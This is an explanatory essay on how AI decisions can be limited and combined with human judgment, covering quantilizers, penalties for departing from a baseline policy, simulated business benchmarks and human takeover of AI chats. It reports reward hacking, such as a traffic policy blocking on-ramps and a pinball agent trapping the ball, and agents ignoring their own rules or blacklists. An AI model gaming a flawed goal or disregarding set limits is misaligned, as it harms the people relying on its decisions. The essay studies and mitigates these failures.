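Suppose half of the patients look frail, and the records don't show which ones. Without the drug, 40% of the frail patients and 80% of the others recover, and the drug raises both rates by 10 percentage points. The doctors treat 80% of the frail patients and 20% of the others, and 65% of all patients recover. In the records, 58% of treated patients recovered and 72% of untreated ones. A rule of treating nobody would lower recovery from 65% to 60%, but judged by these records it appears to raise recovery to 72%. The rule would pass the confidence test, and more records would make it more certain to pass.

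Choosing at random whether each AI revision takes effect would solve the problem. The doctor would write down a decision first, the system would propose a change, and a coin flip would determine which the patient gets. Frailty would then be equally common among patients who get the doctor's decision and those who get the revision. Randomizing is ethical only if both options are acceptable, so it suits small revisions better than drastic ones.

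### Adding a little of the AI's forecast

The condition that Byun and Wilder place on the overlap in errors comes from studying rules that add $b$ times the AI's forecast to the person's own. They assume that the person's forecast $\phi_H$ is calibrated, meaning that it doesn't systematically overreact or underreact, and that all quantities are measured from their averages. Adding $b\,\phi_{AI}$ then reduces the mean squared error by

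$$2bc-b^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\phi_{AI}),\qquad c=\mathrm{Cov}(\theta,\phi_{AI})-\mathrm{Cov}(\phi_H,\phi_{AI})$$

where $\theta$ is the truth. A small positive $b$ helps if $c$ is positive, so the AI's forecast has to move with the truth more than it moves with the person's forecast.

A scientist predicting the results of experiments can measure how the two forecasts move together by asking the AI for many predictions, which is cheap. Measuring how the AI's forecast moves with the truth requires running the experiments. If she knows only that $\mathrm{Cov}(\theta,\phi_{AI})$ is at least $\delta$, some positive $b$ is sure to help exactly when $\delta$ is greater than $\mathrm{Cov}(\phi_H,\phi_{AI})$. This is Byun and Wilder's condition in another form, because the more the errors overlap, the more closely the forecasts move together. The largest reduction she can be sure of is

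$$\frac{\big(\delta-\mathrm{Cov}(\phi_H,\phi_{AI})\big)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(\phi_{AI})}$$

Uncertainty about the AI's covariance with the truth reduces the improvement that the scientist can guarantee. Suppose that the truth has a variance of 1, that each forecast explains half of that variance, and that the errors are independent once the truth is known. The covariance between the forecasts is then 0.25. If the scientist knows that the AI's covariance with the truth is 0.5, she sets $b$ to 0.5 and cuts her error by 25%. If she is sure only that it is at least 0.3, a $b$ of 0.1 gives the largest guaranteed improvement. It is certain to cut her error by at least 1%, and actually cuts it by 9%. If she is sure only that the covariance is at least 0.2, no positive $b$ is certain to help, even though the AI is as good as before.

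Byun and Wilder's data suggest that calibrating people's forecasts can reduce error much more than adding an AI's forecasts. For the 43 social science experiments, calibration halved the mean squared error of the human forecasts, from 0.0104 to 0.0052. Adding forecasts from an AI given ordinary instructions then reduced it by about 3%. On ForecastBench, calibration reduced the error from 0.514 to 0.154, and adding the AI's forecasts left it at 0.154.

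### Choosing at random from good human-like actions

If the measured outcome leaves out something important, more records only make a system more confident about a gain in the wrong thing. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer as a partial answer. It ranks the actions a person might take by how well they meet the stated goal, then picks one at random from the top fraction $q$. When $q$ is 1 it imitates people, and as $q$ approaches zero it picks the highest-scoring action a person might take.

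Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the reasoning. Let $D(a)$ be the probability that a person takes action $a$, let $Q(a)$ be the probability that the quantilizer does, and let $h(a)$ be harm that the stated goal ignores. Picking from the best share $q$ can't make any action more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was, so $Q(a)\le D(a)/q$. If $h$ is never negative, it follows that

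$$\mathbb{E}_Q[h]=\sum_a Q(a)\,h(a)\ \le\ \frac1q\sum_a D(a)\,h(a)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_D[h]}{q}$$

According to *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of the idea, picking from the top 10% of actions causes at most ten times as much expected harm as picking from the whole range, and picking from the top 1% causes at most 100 times as much.

For example, suppose a manager might draw up any of 1,000 equally likely delivery plans. Two of them break a safety rule, and each of those causes $1,000 of harm that the goal doesn't include, so the expected harm is $2. In the worst case, both rank among the top 100, and a quantilizer with a $q$ of 10% picks one of them 2% of the time, which raises the expected harm to $20. With a $q$ of 1%, the expected harm can reach $200. A system that always picks the top plan may cause the full $1,000 every time. If it can also invent plans that no manager would draw up,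 there is no limit to the harm.

The bound can fail if $h$ is sometimes negative. Suppose half of the plans leave drivers time to help customers, which is worth $1,000 that the goal ignores, and the other half rush the drivers and cause $1,000 of damage that it also ignores. These effects average zero across all plans, so the bound would limit the expected damage to twice zero, which is zero. But if the rushed plans all score higher on the goal, a quantilizer with a $q$ of 50% picks only those and does $1,000 of damage each time.

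Carey extends the guarantee to this case. If the ignored benefit of an action is never more than $c$, the quantilizer may lose a further $c(1-q)/q$, which is $1,000 here. If ignored benefits have no limit, imitating people always has a better guarantee than a quantilizer, unless ignored losses are small enough that maximising the goal is safer than both. Ignored benefits matter for human decisions in particular, because people do many useful things that nobody thinks to include in a goal.

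Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed goals. In Video Pinball, for instance, a player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. On all three tasks, the quantilizers did better on the true goal than a system that maximised the flawed one. Compared with plain imitation of people, a quantilizer with a $q$ of 1% did clearly better at moving a simulated hopping robot, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks.

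Video Pinball was one of those two, and it is the only one of the three tasks where the theorem applies. A shortage of examples may explain the disappointing result, since the best 1% of 380 recorded games is fewer than four. According to the paper's abstract, quantilizers outperformed the baselines on these tasks, but this is true only of the maximisation baseline, not the imitation baseline.

MIRI adds that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If a disaster requires three particular actions in a row, and the system picks each one separately from the top 10%, the sequence can become 1,000 times as likely as when people choose the actions. If the system picks among whole plans instead, the sequence becomes at most ten times as likely, but the range of plans people might make is much harder to describe.

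### Distance in actions and distance in situations

A more common approach lets the AI optimise the flawed goal but subtracts a penalty for moving away from the baseline policy. Developers often train chatbots this way, penalising the model according to how far its response probabilities move from those of an earlier version. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) explains why a penalty on individual actions can fail when earlier decisions affect later ones.

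In one of their simulations, a policy gives insulin to patients with diabetes, and its flawed goal puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. The policy learns to give slightly less at each step. Each dose is close to what the baseline would give, but the patients' glucose levels end up far outside the healthy range.

Small changes to each step can add up to a large change in the outcome. Someone who steps left or right with equal probability will usually be within about 200 steps of the starting point after 10,000 steps. If the probability of stepping left rises to 52%, the expected position is 400 steps to the left, where the original walker would almost never end up. A penalty on the change in each step would be very small for a difference of two percentage points.

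Laidlaw and colleagues propose penalising distance in the situations a policy reaches, or more precisely in how often it reaches each situation and takes each action there. They measure this by the square root of the chi-squared divergence:

$$\Delta=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\frac{\mu(s,a)}{\mu_B(s,a)}-1\right]}$$

where $\mu(s,a)$ is how often the new policy is in situation $s$ and takes action $a$, and $\mu_B(s,a)$ is the same for the baseline. A policy that spends a lot of time in situations that are rare under the baseline has a large $\Delta$. Let $r$ be the correlation between the flawed goal and the true one under the baseline. If the new policy never reaches a situation that the baseline never reaches, then

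$$G_{\text{true}}\ \ge\ \frac1r\Big(G_{\text{flawed}}-\sqrt{1-r^2}\;\Delta\Big)$$

where each $G$ is the gain over the baseline, measured in standard deviations of that goal under the baseline. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on distance in actions can give a lower bound of this kind.

For a one-off choice, a quantilizer that picks from the best share $q$ has a $\Delta$ of exactly $\sqrt{1/q-1}$. The table shows the guarantees the formula then gives if scores on the flawed goal are normally distributed under the baseline.

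| Share of actions | Gain on the flawed goal | $\Delta$ | Guaranteed true gain, $r=0.8$ | Guaranteed true gain, $r=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best 50% | 0.80 | 1.00 | +0.25 | +0.40 |
| Best 25% | 1.27 | 1.73 | +0.29 | +0.57 |
| Best 10% | 1.75 | 3.00 | −0.06 | +0.50 |
| Best 1% | 2.67 | 9.95 | −4.13 | −1.86 |

A negative entry means the formula can't rule out a loss, though the actual result may still be a gain. With either correlation, the guarantee is best for a moderate departure from the baseline and disappears for an extreme one, even though the gain on the flawed goal keeps rising. But measuring $r$ requires some way of observing the true goal.

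Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in several simulations. The table gives the median true score over five runs for three of these simulations. Scores closer to zero are better, and the traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

| Policy | Traffic control | Pandemic measures | Glucose control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Flawed goal, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
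| Penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Training on the true goal | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Without a penalty, the result was far worse than the baseline every time. In traffic control, for example, the system blocked motorway on-ramps so that cars already on the motorway could go faster. The penalty on actions prevented such failures, but in the pandemic and glucose simulations the results were no better than the baseline. The penalty on situations and actions improved all three scores. It achieved most of the possible gain in glucose control but only a small part of it in the pandemic simulation.

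These results use the strength of each penalty that gave the best true score, which a real developer wouldn't have. One variant, based only on situations and a different measure of distance, had a good median in traffic control, −1.34, but its standard deviation across runs was 22.6, so at least one run must have gone badly wrong.

### When no penalty is right

A penalty for departing from the baseline works only if it can be strong enough to discourage bad departures without also discouraging good ones. Suppose the baseline scores 10 on the flawed goal, and the policy people want scores 20 at a distance of 4 from the baseline. A third policy exploits the flaw and scores 100 at a distance of 6. The wanted policy beats the baseline only if the penalty is below 2.5 per unit of distance, and it beats the exploit only if the penalty is above 40, so no penalty works. If the exploit were at a distance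 of 50, any penalty between about 1.7 and 2.5 would work.

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, checked how often a suitable penalty exists. In each of four gridworlds (small simulated worlds made of squares), they trained a safe policy, an exploiting policy and a policy that pursued the true goal. They then looked for any penalty on distance in the situations reached that would rank the true-goal policy first. They used two measures of distance and two ways of turning the trained systems into policies, which gave 16 combinations across the four gridworlds, each with ten runs.

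In nine of the 16 combinations, no penalty worked in any run. No penalty ever worked in the Rocks and Diamonds world, where a switch changes the recorded reward for moving rocks from −1 to +10. In another world, Absent Supervisor, a suitable penalty existed in 40% to 100% of runs.

The test ranked only existing policies. Training new ones with the penalty might have produced an intermediate policy that did better than the baseline. The people who ran the test were also proposing a competing method. Still, the calculation makes the result credible.

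Opryshko and colleagues instead suggest testing each new experience before the system learns from it. The system forecasts how it would behave with and without the experience, scores both versions with its current estimate of the goal, and accepts the experience only if the score doesn't fall. If the estimate is always within $\varepsilon$ of the true value, an accepted change can lower true performance by at most $2\varepsilon$, because the estimate may be $\varepsilon$ too high for the version with the experience and $\varepsilon$ too low for the version without it. A hundred accepted changes could therefore lower performance by up to $200\varepsilon$.

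The method did about as well as training on the true goal in all seven environments tested. However, it needs initial data free of exploits, and it fails if the initial estimate already rewards the wrong behaviour.

Staying close to the baseline is also a poor choice when the baseline is bad. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) instead uses a weak baseline for comparison. People say whether they prefer the AI's behaviour or the baseline's, and the algorithm then lowers the value that the AI's flawed goal assigns to the behaviour they dislike. In simulations, this needed far fewer comparisons than learning a goal from scratch. But the AI has to misbehave before anyone can object, so the method should be used on simulated or hypothetical decisions before a system revises real ones.

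### Safe compared with the baseline, on average

Nearly all of these theorems define safety relative to what people already do. If the doctors' practice causes one avoidable death in every 200 patients, a new policy that causes deaths at the same rate counts as safe. The budget in Wendl and colleagues' method is an exception, but it requires a conservative policy that already meets an absolute standard.

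The theorems also mostly concern averages over cases, whereas the distance bound on a revision limit holds for each case. Suppose that, among 10,000 patients, a rule cures 300 who would not have recovered under their doctors but kills 20 who would have. It raises the recovery rate by 2.8 points and will pass the confidence test if there are enough records. The hospital could apply the test to expected shortfall instead of the average, but 1,000 records contain only ten cases in the worst 1%, so the estimate would be very uncertain.

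Quantilizers offer some protection for the tail without needing such an estimate. Because no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely, the average of the quantilizer's worst share $\alpha$ of cases is at least as good as the average of people's worst share $q\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{ES}_\alpha(\text{quantilizer})\ \ge\ \mathrm{ES}_{q\alpha}(\text{people})$$

This holds whatever the stated goal leaves out, even if some of the ignored effects are benefits. With a $q$ of 10%, the quantilizer's worst 1% of cases can't be worse on average than people's worst 0.1%. How much protection this gives depends on how rare human disasters are. If people cause a disaster in one of every 1,000 cases, the quantilizer's worst 1% may consist entirely of disasters, but if they cause one in every 100,000, disasters can make up at most one-hundredth of that 1%.

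## How do AI systems that decide alone perform, on average and at their worst?

There is little reason to keep an AI's decisions close to human ones if it would do better alone, even in its bad runs. A recent model seems to have met that condition in at least one well-known business game. In other settings, the same kind of system usually does well but occasionally fails by an enormous margin.

### The case for autonomy

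Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, gave three psychological tests of decision-making to five language models and 360 people. In one, the Iowa Gambling Task, players draw cards from four decks and have to learn that the two decks with the biggest immediate rewards lose in the long run. All five models did significantly better than the people. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones would probably do at least as well.

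In a second test, the Cambridge Gambling Task, players see ten boxes, some red and some blue, and stake points on the colour of the one that hides a coin. Three models outscored the people, one matched them and one did worse. The two top scorers staked around 90% of their points whether the odds were six to four or nine to one, while people staked about a quarter at six to four and more as the odds improved.

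Large bets make sense in this test because only the total score counts, but they could ruin a business that repeatedly risks its own capital. Someone who starts with $100 and stakes 90% of their money on each of ten even-money bets, with a 60% chance of winning each one, ends up with less than $1 if they win six. Staking 25% each time would leave $121.

The strongest evidence for letting AI decide alone comes from the Beer Distribution Game, a classroom simulation of a supply chain. Each week, a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory decide how much to order from the next firm up the chain. They can't talk to each other, only the retailer sees what customers buy, and deliveries typically take two weeks. The players try to keep down the total cost of surplus stock and late orders. People tend to overreact, so a small rise in demand becomes a much larger swing in orders further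 up the chain, which is known as the bullwhip effect.

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, replaced all four players with copies of a language model and compared their costs with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played under the same conditions. Without any special help, teams of GPT-5 mini had costs 33% lower than the student teams, and teams of Qwen-3 4B, a small model, had costs 77% lower. The best tuned arrangement cut costs by 80%. In an earlier article on the project, *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous* (2026), the best result was a 67% reduction, with a different model, Llama 4 Maverick.

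Qwen's worst result matters more here than its average. Its most expensive game out of 30 cost 2,847. The published percentages imply that the student teams averaged about 5,900 or 6,900, depending on which model's percentage is used in the calculation. Either way, Qwen's worst game cost less than half as much as an average student game. Because students in this game place panic orders rather than safe but suboptimal ones, a tight revision limit would have kept the AI close to those orders and probably made the results worse.

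The students may be a reasonable stand-in for managers, since earlier research that Long and colleagues cite found similar results for both groups. A bigger concern is that the models may well have learned about the game in training. Business schools have used it for decades, and its customers order four units a week for four weeks and eight a week after that.

Long and colleagues also attach four conditions to their results. The most important is a capable model, because older models' costs were roughly double the students', and two models broke basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases. The others are limits on what the AI can order, well-worded instructions (mainly for weaker models) and carefully chosen information. Telling the models what customers were buying that week reduced costs, but advanced models did worse when they also received five weeks of history and an analysis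 of how much demand varied.

### Thirty runs of the same game

The table shows how much costs varied when Long and colleagues ran the game 30 times with each arrangement. The spread is the standard deviation divided by the average. The two cost figures for the budget limit are calculated from the percentage reductions in the paper.

| Arrangement | Average cost | Spread | Most expensive game |
|---|---|---|---|
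| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 52% | 8,912 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 45% | 8,644 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
| Qwen-3 4B with a budget limit | about 1,240 | 12% | about 1,570 |
| Qwen-3 4B after extra training | 952 | 13% | 1,353 |

With 30 games, the cost of the most expensive one is the observed expected shortfall for the worst 3.3%. GPT-5 mini's games cost a third less than the students' on average, but its worst game cost between a quarter and a half more than the students' average. The comparison uses only average costs for the students, so it doesn't show whether their worst games cost even more.

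Even when customer demand stayed at four units every week, orders differed from one run to the next, and the differences grew over time and further up the chain. An unusual order changes a firm's stock, which changes its next order and the orders its supplier has to meet. Long and colleagues call this the agent bullwhip effect.

Asking the model for 10 or 100 answers to each decision and taking the most common one didn't make the results more reliable, because the model's mistakes were systematic and didn't cancel out. For example, it overreacted to late orders and ignored goods already on the way.

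A budget limit that capped total spending at twice total customer demand did help, reducing the cost of Qwen's most expensive game by 45% and its average cost by 22%. (Another part of the paper puts the average saving from a budget limit at only 3% for this model.) The cap works much like a revision limit but starts from customer demand instead of a human order, so limiting an AI's worst decisions doesn't always require a person to decide first. But the cap needs a good reference point, and a real firm has to forecast total demand, which the designers of a simulation know in advance. Long and colleagues warn that a limit can easily be too loose to protect or too tight to allow a proper response.

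Training the model on simulated games worked even better, as long as it learned from costs across the whole chain. Training a separate model for each firm on that firm's own costs gave worse results than no extra training. A firm's own costs are a misspecified objective because they leave out the costs its orders create for the other three firms.

### When the average hides enormous errors

Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (*Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, 2026) measured variation in a task from a 2016 competition. Teams of statisticians had each written a program to estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 simulated datasets, without seeing the data. Perrett and colleagues gave the same instructions to ChatGPT Codex 5.2 and collected 20 programs.

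Three of the 20 programs didn't run. Another five produced absurd results, the worst of them with a typical error of more than 200 billion standard deviations of the outcome. Researchers usually call an effect of 0.8 standard deviations large. Eight programs gave estimates close in quality to those of middle-ranking human entries, and all eight used an existing software package for the difficult part. The remaining four avoided absurd results but did less well than those eight.

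Typical errors among the human entries had a standard deviation of 0.029. For the AI's programs it was about 58 billion, and still 709 after Perrett and colleagues removed the two largest values. The AI's errors varied more even though they came from repeated attempts by one model, while the human entries came from different teams using different methods. This doesn't show that people rarely make large errors in statistics, because entrants to an expert competition are a select group. Newer models may also do better.

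Many of these failures would be easy to catch. A program that doesn't run can't do much harm if somebody notices, and a simple rule could reject any estimate of a treatment effect above, for example, ten standard deviations. One of the five bad programs would probably pass that rule, because its typical error was about three standard deviations. The AI's own uncertainty estimates wouldn't be a reliable acceptance test, because nearly all its programs gave 95% ranges that contained the true answer less than 95% of the time.

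Errors in stock recommendations are harder to spot because they look like ordinary analysis. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026), a working paper from the Spanish securities regulator CNMV, reports a test in which four AI services scored the 35 companies in Spain's main share index every month for ten months. One answer about Amadeus used the accounts of a different company, Amadeus Fire. Another gave a weighted score of 0.71 when the correct figure was 0.56. In some cases, a model flagged its own mistake and then kept using the wrong number.

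Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk chose not to give error rates, because these depend heavily on the instructions and the model, but they do report portfolio returns. Each month, the researchers bet on the five highest-scoring companies and against the five lowest. Portfolios based on simple questions beat the index by 0.35% a month, which is indistinguishable from zero. Detailed instructions raised this to 2.24%, and having a person review and correct the answers raised it to 3.04%.

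A gain of 3.04% a month would compound to about 43% a year, which is hard to believe as a lasting advantage. The test lasted only ten months, so luck could explain much of the results.

Human correction of faulty calculations also seems to have helped the average gain more than the spread, so it doesn't necessarily make a portfolio safer. The paper reports the ratio of each portfolio's average gain over the index to its monthly standard deviation, from which one can recover the standard deviation. Compared with detailed instructions alone, correction raised the standard deviation from about 3.7% to 4.9% for ChatGPT and from 3.3% to 5.4% for Perplexity, barely changed it for Gemini, and lowered it from 7.1% to 4.8% for DeepSeek.

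### Running a simulated business

Some newer tests have an AI run a business for a long period, so that early mistakes can accumulate. In *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026), the AI runs a cross-border shop, with products and supplier prices taken from real Alibaba.com listings. Pan and colleagues tested 15 models, ten times each. The models' average final wealth ranged from $20,856 to $188,488, and 51% of all runs lost money. Only four models kept their starting capital in every run.

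Experts wrote fixed programs for running the shop, using only information that the models could also see, and the best program earned more than twice the best model's average. It estimates demand, updates those estimates from sales, and uses them to set prices and reorder stock. The experts may have had more chances to refine their program than a model has in a single run. Even so, the result suggests that an AI could start from human judgment, written down as a baseline policy, without asking a person to make every decision.

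*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports the result of every run as well as the average. Each of 18 models did five runs, starting each with 100,000 yuan and managing up to four online stores for a simulated year. Four of the models went bankrupt in at least one run. GPT-5.6 Sol earned by far the most, finishing with an average of about 1.43 million yuan, but it ranked 16th at avoiding fraudulent suppliers. Claude Opus 4.7 was best at avoiding fraud and earned a middling profit.

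GPT-5.6 Sol's record is acceptable if fraud losses are small compared with profits, as they evidently were in this simulation. Ranking models by average profit would be a poor guide for a business where one bad supplier could cause bankruptcy or injure customers. An independent replication would be useful, because Fan and several colleagues work for the team that makes Alibaba's Qwen models, one of which came first among the open-weight models.

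In *YC-Bench* (2026), a simulation of a start-up company, only three of 12 models increased their starting capital. Failure to detect clients acting in bad faith accounted for 47% of bankruptcies. One model wrote itself a correct rule and immediately ignored it, and another took work from a client on its own blacklist. These two cases illustrate why software outside the model should enforce any limit on its decisions.

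In *CEO Arena* (2026), eight models and a rule-based program run competing companies for 500 simulated days. The paper also repeats the contest with the program in each model's place, which helps separate the model's ability from the advantages of its position. It ranks competitors by average score but also reports each one's bankruptcy rate, based on 24 companies.

### When people step in after the AI has acted

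Another way to limit an AI's mistakes is to let it act first and have people take over when something goes wrong. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, using a field experiment at Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace, in August 2024. The experiment randomly assigned 647 customer service workers either to handle all their chats themselves or to supervise an AI that handled some of the simpler ones.

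The experiment covered 680,676 chats, but the AI handled only 11,069 of them, or 1.6%. Across all chats, service became slightly faster and customer ratings didn't change significantly. For the simpler chats that the AI could take on, ratings fell by 0.41 on a five-point scale. Ratings for the other chats rose by 0.09, probably because the time the AI saved let workers give those customers more attention.

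Wang and colleagues then matched each AI chat with a similar chat that a person had handled from the start. The table groups the AI chats by what caused a person to take over.

| Reason a person took over | Share of AI chats | Duration | Customers who made contact again | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software detected a problem beyond the AI's ability | 44.1% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
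| Software detected a frustrated customer | 8.6% | +50% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| The worker decided to step in | 12.3% | +10% | −3 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| Nobody took over | 35.0% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

The durations differ from the percentages in the paper because its estimates are logarithmic. An estimate of 0.408, for example, means an increase of 50%, not 40.8%.

People rescued chats well after technical failures, though they took some extra time. They did much worse with frustrated customers. Wang and colleagues think workers saw little chance of recovery in these chats and made less effort, sending about nine messages compared with ten in the others. That difference is small, and the comparison with matched human chats probably exaggerates how badly the rescues went, because the software picked out chats with customers who were already unhappy, while the matched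 chats included both happy and unhappy customers.

The most worrying result, in the last row, is that ratings fell by 0.86 even in chats that nobody took over. These chats should look better than average, since neither the software nor the worker had seen a reason to step in. Weighted by group size, they account for roughly two-thirds of the total fall in ratings. Customers weren't noticeably more likely to contact the company again, so the AI may have solved their problems in a way they disliked. Either way, workers can't correct a decision unless something alerts them to the problem.

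The order of events also matters, because customers at Taobao had already read the AI's replies by the time a worker could correct them. If the worker had to write the first reply, a failed AI revision could leave that reply in place, but customers would wait longer and the worker would save less time. The experiment didn't test that arrangement. It also used an AI system from 2024, and a current one might leave fewer customers unhappy.

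Companies have sometimes reversed course after replacing too many people with AI. According to Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, the payments company Klarna replaced most of its customer service representatives with AI in 2024, then later brought people back because the AI had trouble with complex problems and delicate conversations. The example is a useful warning, but it doesn't show how often the AI failed or how much the failures cost.

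### How many runs would be enough?

The studies differ in how much they reveal about bad outcomes.

| Study | Repetition | Evidence on bad outcomes | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and colleagues | 30 games per arrangement | Spread and highest cost | Students' average cost |
| Perrett and colleagues | 20 programs | Size of each program's typical error | Statisticians, including their spread |
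| Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk | 10 months, four AI services | Examples of errors and monthly variation, but no error rates | The same services with human correction |
| Pan and colleagues | 10 runs per model | Share of runs that lost money | Programs written by experts |
| Fan and colleagues | 5 runs per model | Result of every run, including bankruptcies | Other AI models |
| *CEO Arena* | 24 companies per competitor | Bankruptcy rate | A rule-based program |
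| Wang and colleagues | 11,069 AI chats | Averages for each reason a person took over | Workers without the AI |

Only Perrett and colleagues measure the spread of both AI and human results on the same task. Their evidence clearly favours people, but it covers one model and one kind of work. The Beer Game results favour AI, but they lack a matching figure for the students' worst games. Neither result justifies a general claim about whether people or AI are safer.

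A few runs without a loss are also weak evidence that a system is safe. If a model never loses money in ten runs, its true chance of losing money in a run could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. That upper limit is 45% after five runs without a loss and about 10% after 30.

For the grocery, the AI alone earns the higher average profit only if it makes gross errors in fewer than about 0.58% of orders. Showing that its error rate is below this would take about 515 orders in a row without a gross error. A shop that orders once a day would need 17 months, and the AI's supplier may well have replaced the model by then.

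## Do people and AI together outperform either one alone?

An AI's failures when it decides alone don't show that adding a person would help. Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

The meta-analysis reports differences in standard deviations so that it can compare tasks scored in different ways. People and AI together scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two did better alone (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, they would score 6.4 points higher than people alone and 2.3 points lower than the better of the two.

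The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did better, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI did better, the combination beat people alone by 0.74 but fell short of the AI by 0.54.

The type of task also mattered. When people chose from a fixed set of options, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.27. In creative tasks, such as writing a text, they did better by 0.19, although with only 34 comparisons the true effect could be zero. Explaining the AI's answer or showing its confidence made no significant difference. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance, too few to show whether this helps.

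Comparing the combination with whichever of the person or the AI scored better is slightly biased against the combination. Even if the two are equally good, chance will put one ahead, and the combination has to beat that higher score. This bias is probably too small to explain a loss of 0.54. A bigger limitation is that the AI systems are old. *AutoAnalysis*, a newer collection by the same researchers, covers generative AI but rarely includes a result for the AI alone.

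### Why it matters who is stronger

Suppose a person chooses between two options, sees the AI's choice, and either keeps their own answer or switches. *Beyond AI advice* gives the accuracy of the final answer as

$$P=ha+h(1-a)(1-f)+(1-h)\,a\,c$$

where $h$ is the person's accuracy alone and $a$ is the AI's. When the two disagree, the person switches in a share $c$ of the cases where the AI is right and a share $f$ of those where it is wrong. The formula assumes that the two parties' errors are independent.

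It follows that the final answer is more accurate than both the person's and the AI's only if

$$\frac{1-c}{1-f}\cdot\frac{a}{1-a}\;<\;\frac{h}{1-h}\;<\;\frac{c}{f}\cdot\frac{a}{1-a}$$

The left-hand condition is for beating the AI, and the right-hand one is for beating the person.

Across ten datasets, people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer in 34% of cases when it was right and 20% when it was wrong. At those rates, with an AI that is right 80% of the time, the two together beat either one alone only if the person's own accuracy is between about 77% and 87%. Someone who is right 70% of the time improves to about 75%, still below the AI's 80%. To match the AI, that person would have to accept about 53% of the correct advice they disagree with, without accepting any more of the wrong advice.

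Vaccaro and colleagues plausibly suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI, but the formula produces much the same pattern even if everyone handles disagreements equally well. This is because a weaker person has more chances to reject correct advice and fewer correct answers of their own to keep.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Agreement can mislead people too. Amin and colleagues describe a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them has examined a patient and flags the disease, the probability that the patient has it is 6.5%. If both flag it, and they relied on separate evidence, the probability rises to 83.1%.

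Now suppose the AI only rereads the doctor's scan and always reaches the same verdict. Its flag adds no information, so the probability of disease stays at 6.5%. A doctor who takes the second flag as independent confirmation will act as if the probability were 83.1%, and about 14 of every 15 patients treated will be healthy.

This mistake is known as correlation neglect. In Amin and colleagues' model, a person and an AI estimate an unknown quantity, each from many small pieces of evidence. The overlap $\lambda$ is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. The person knows how reliable the AI is but treats all its evidence as new. The mean squared error of the person's final estimate is then

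$$\frac1T+\frac{2\lambda\tau_A}{T^2},\qquad T=\tau_0+\tau_H+\tau_A$$

where $\tau_H$ and $\tau_A$ measure how informative the person's and the AI's evidence is, and $\tau_0$ does the same for what everyone knows beforehand. The first term is the error the person would have if none of the evidence overlapped, and the second is the penalty for overlap. The person alone has an error of $1/(\tau_0+\tau_H)$, and the AI alone has an error of $1/(\tau_0+\tau_A)$.

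The table shows the errors for an overlap of 70% and $\tau_0 = \tau_H = 1$. The last column gives the errors if the person allows for the overlap correctly.

| AI's evidence ($\tau_A$) | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | Person using the AI correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.500 | 0.714 | 0.514 | 0.489 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.489 | 0.459 |
| 1.4 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.464 | 0.416 |

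The weak AI makes the person's estimate worse, even though the AI has some new information and the person knows exactly how reliable it is. When the AI is as good as the person, the two together do slightly better than either alone. With the strongest AI, the person's involvement makes the estimate worse than the AI's own.

In general, if the overlap is below one half, even a weak AI helps the person. Above that, it helps only if $\tau_A$ exceeds $(\tau_0+\tau_H)(2\lambda-1)$, which is 0.8 in this example. If the overlap is above

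$$\bar\lambda=\frac12+\frac{\tau_H}{2(\tau_0+\tau_H)}$$

or 75% here, the combination never beats both parties, however good the AI is.

Amin and colleagues conclude that AI alone eventually becomes the best choice if AI keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better. This conclusion is too strong for fields where people have a lot of information that the AI can't get. In the model, the AI can use only part of the available evidence, so it may stop improving before AI alone becomes the best choice.

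The main field evidence Amin and colleagues cite is a 2023 radiology experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. According to Amin and colleagues, giving radiologists the AI's predictions worsened their diagnoses in some circumstances, because they combined the predictions with their own information imperfectly. This fits the model but doesn't confirm its thresholds, since nobody has yet measured the overlap coefficient in real fields such as medical diagnosis.

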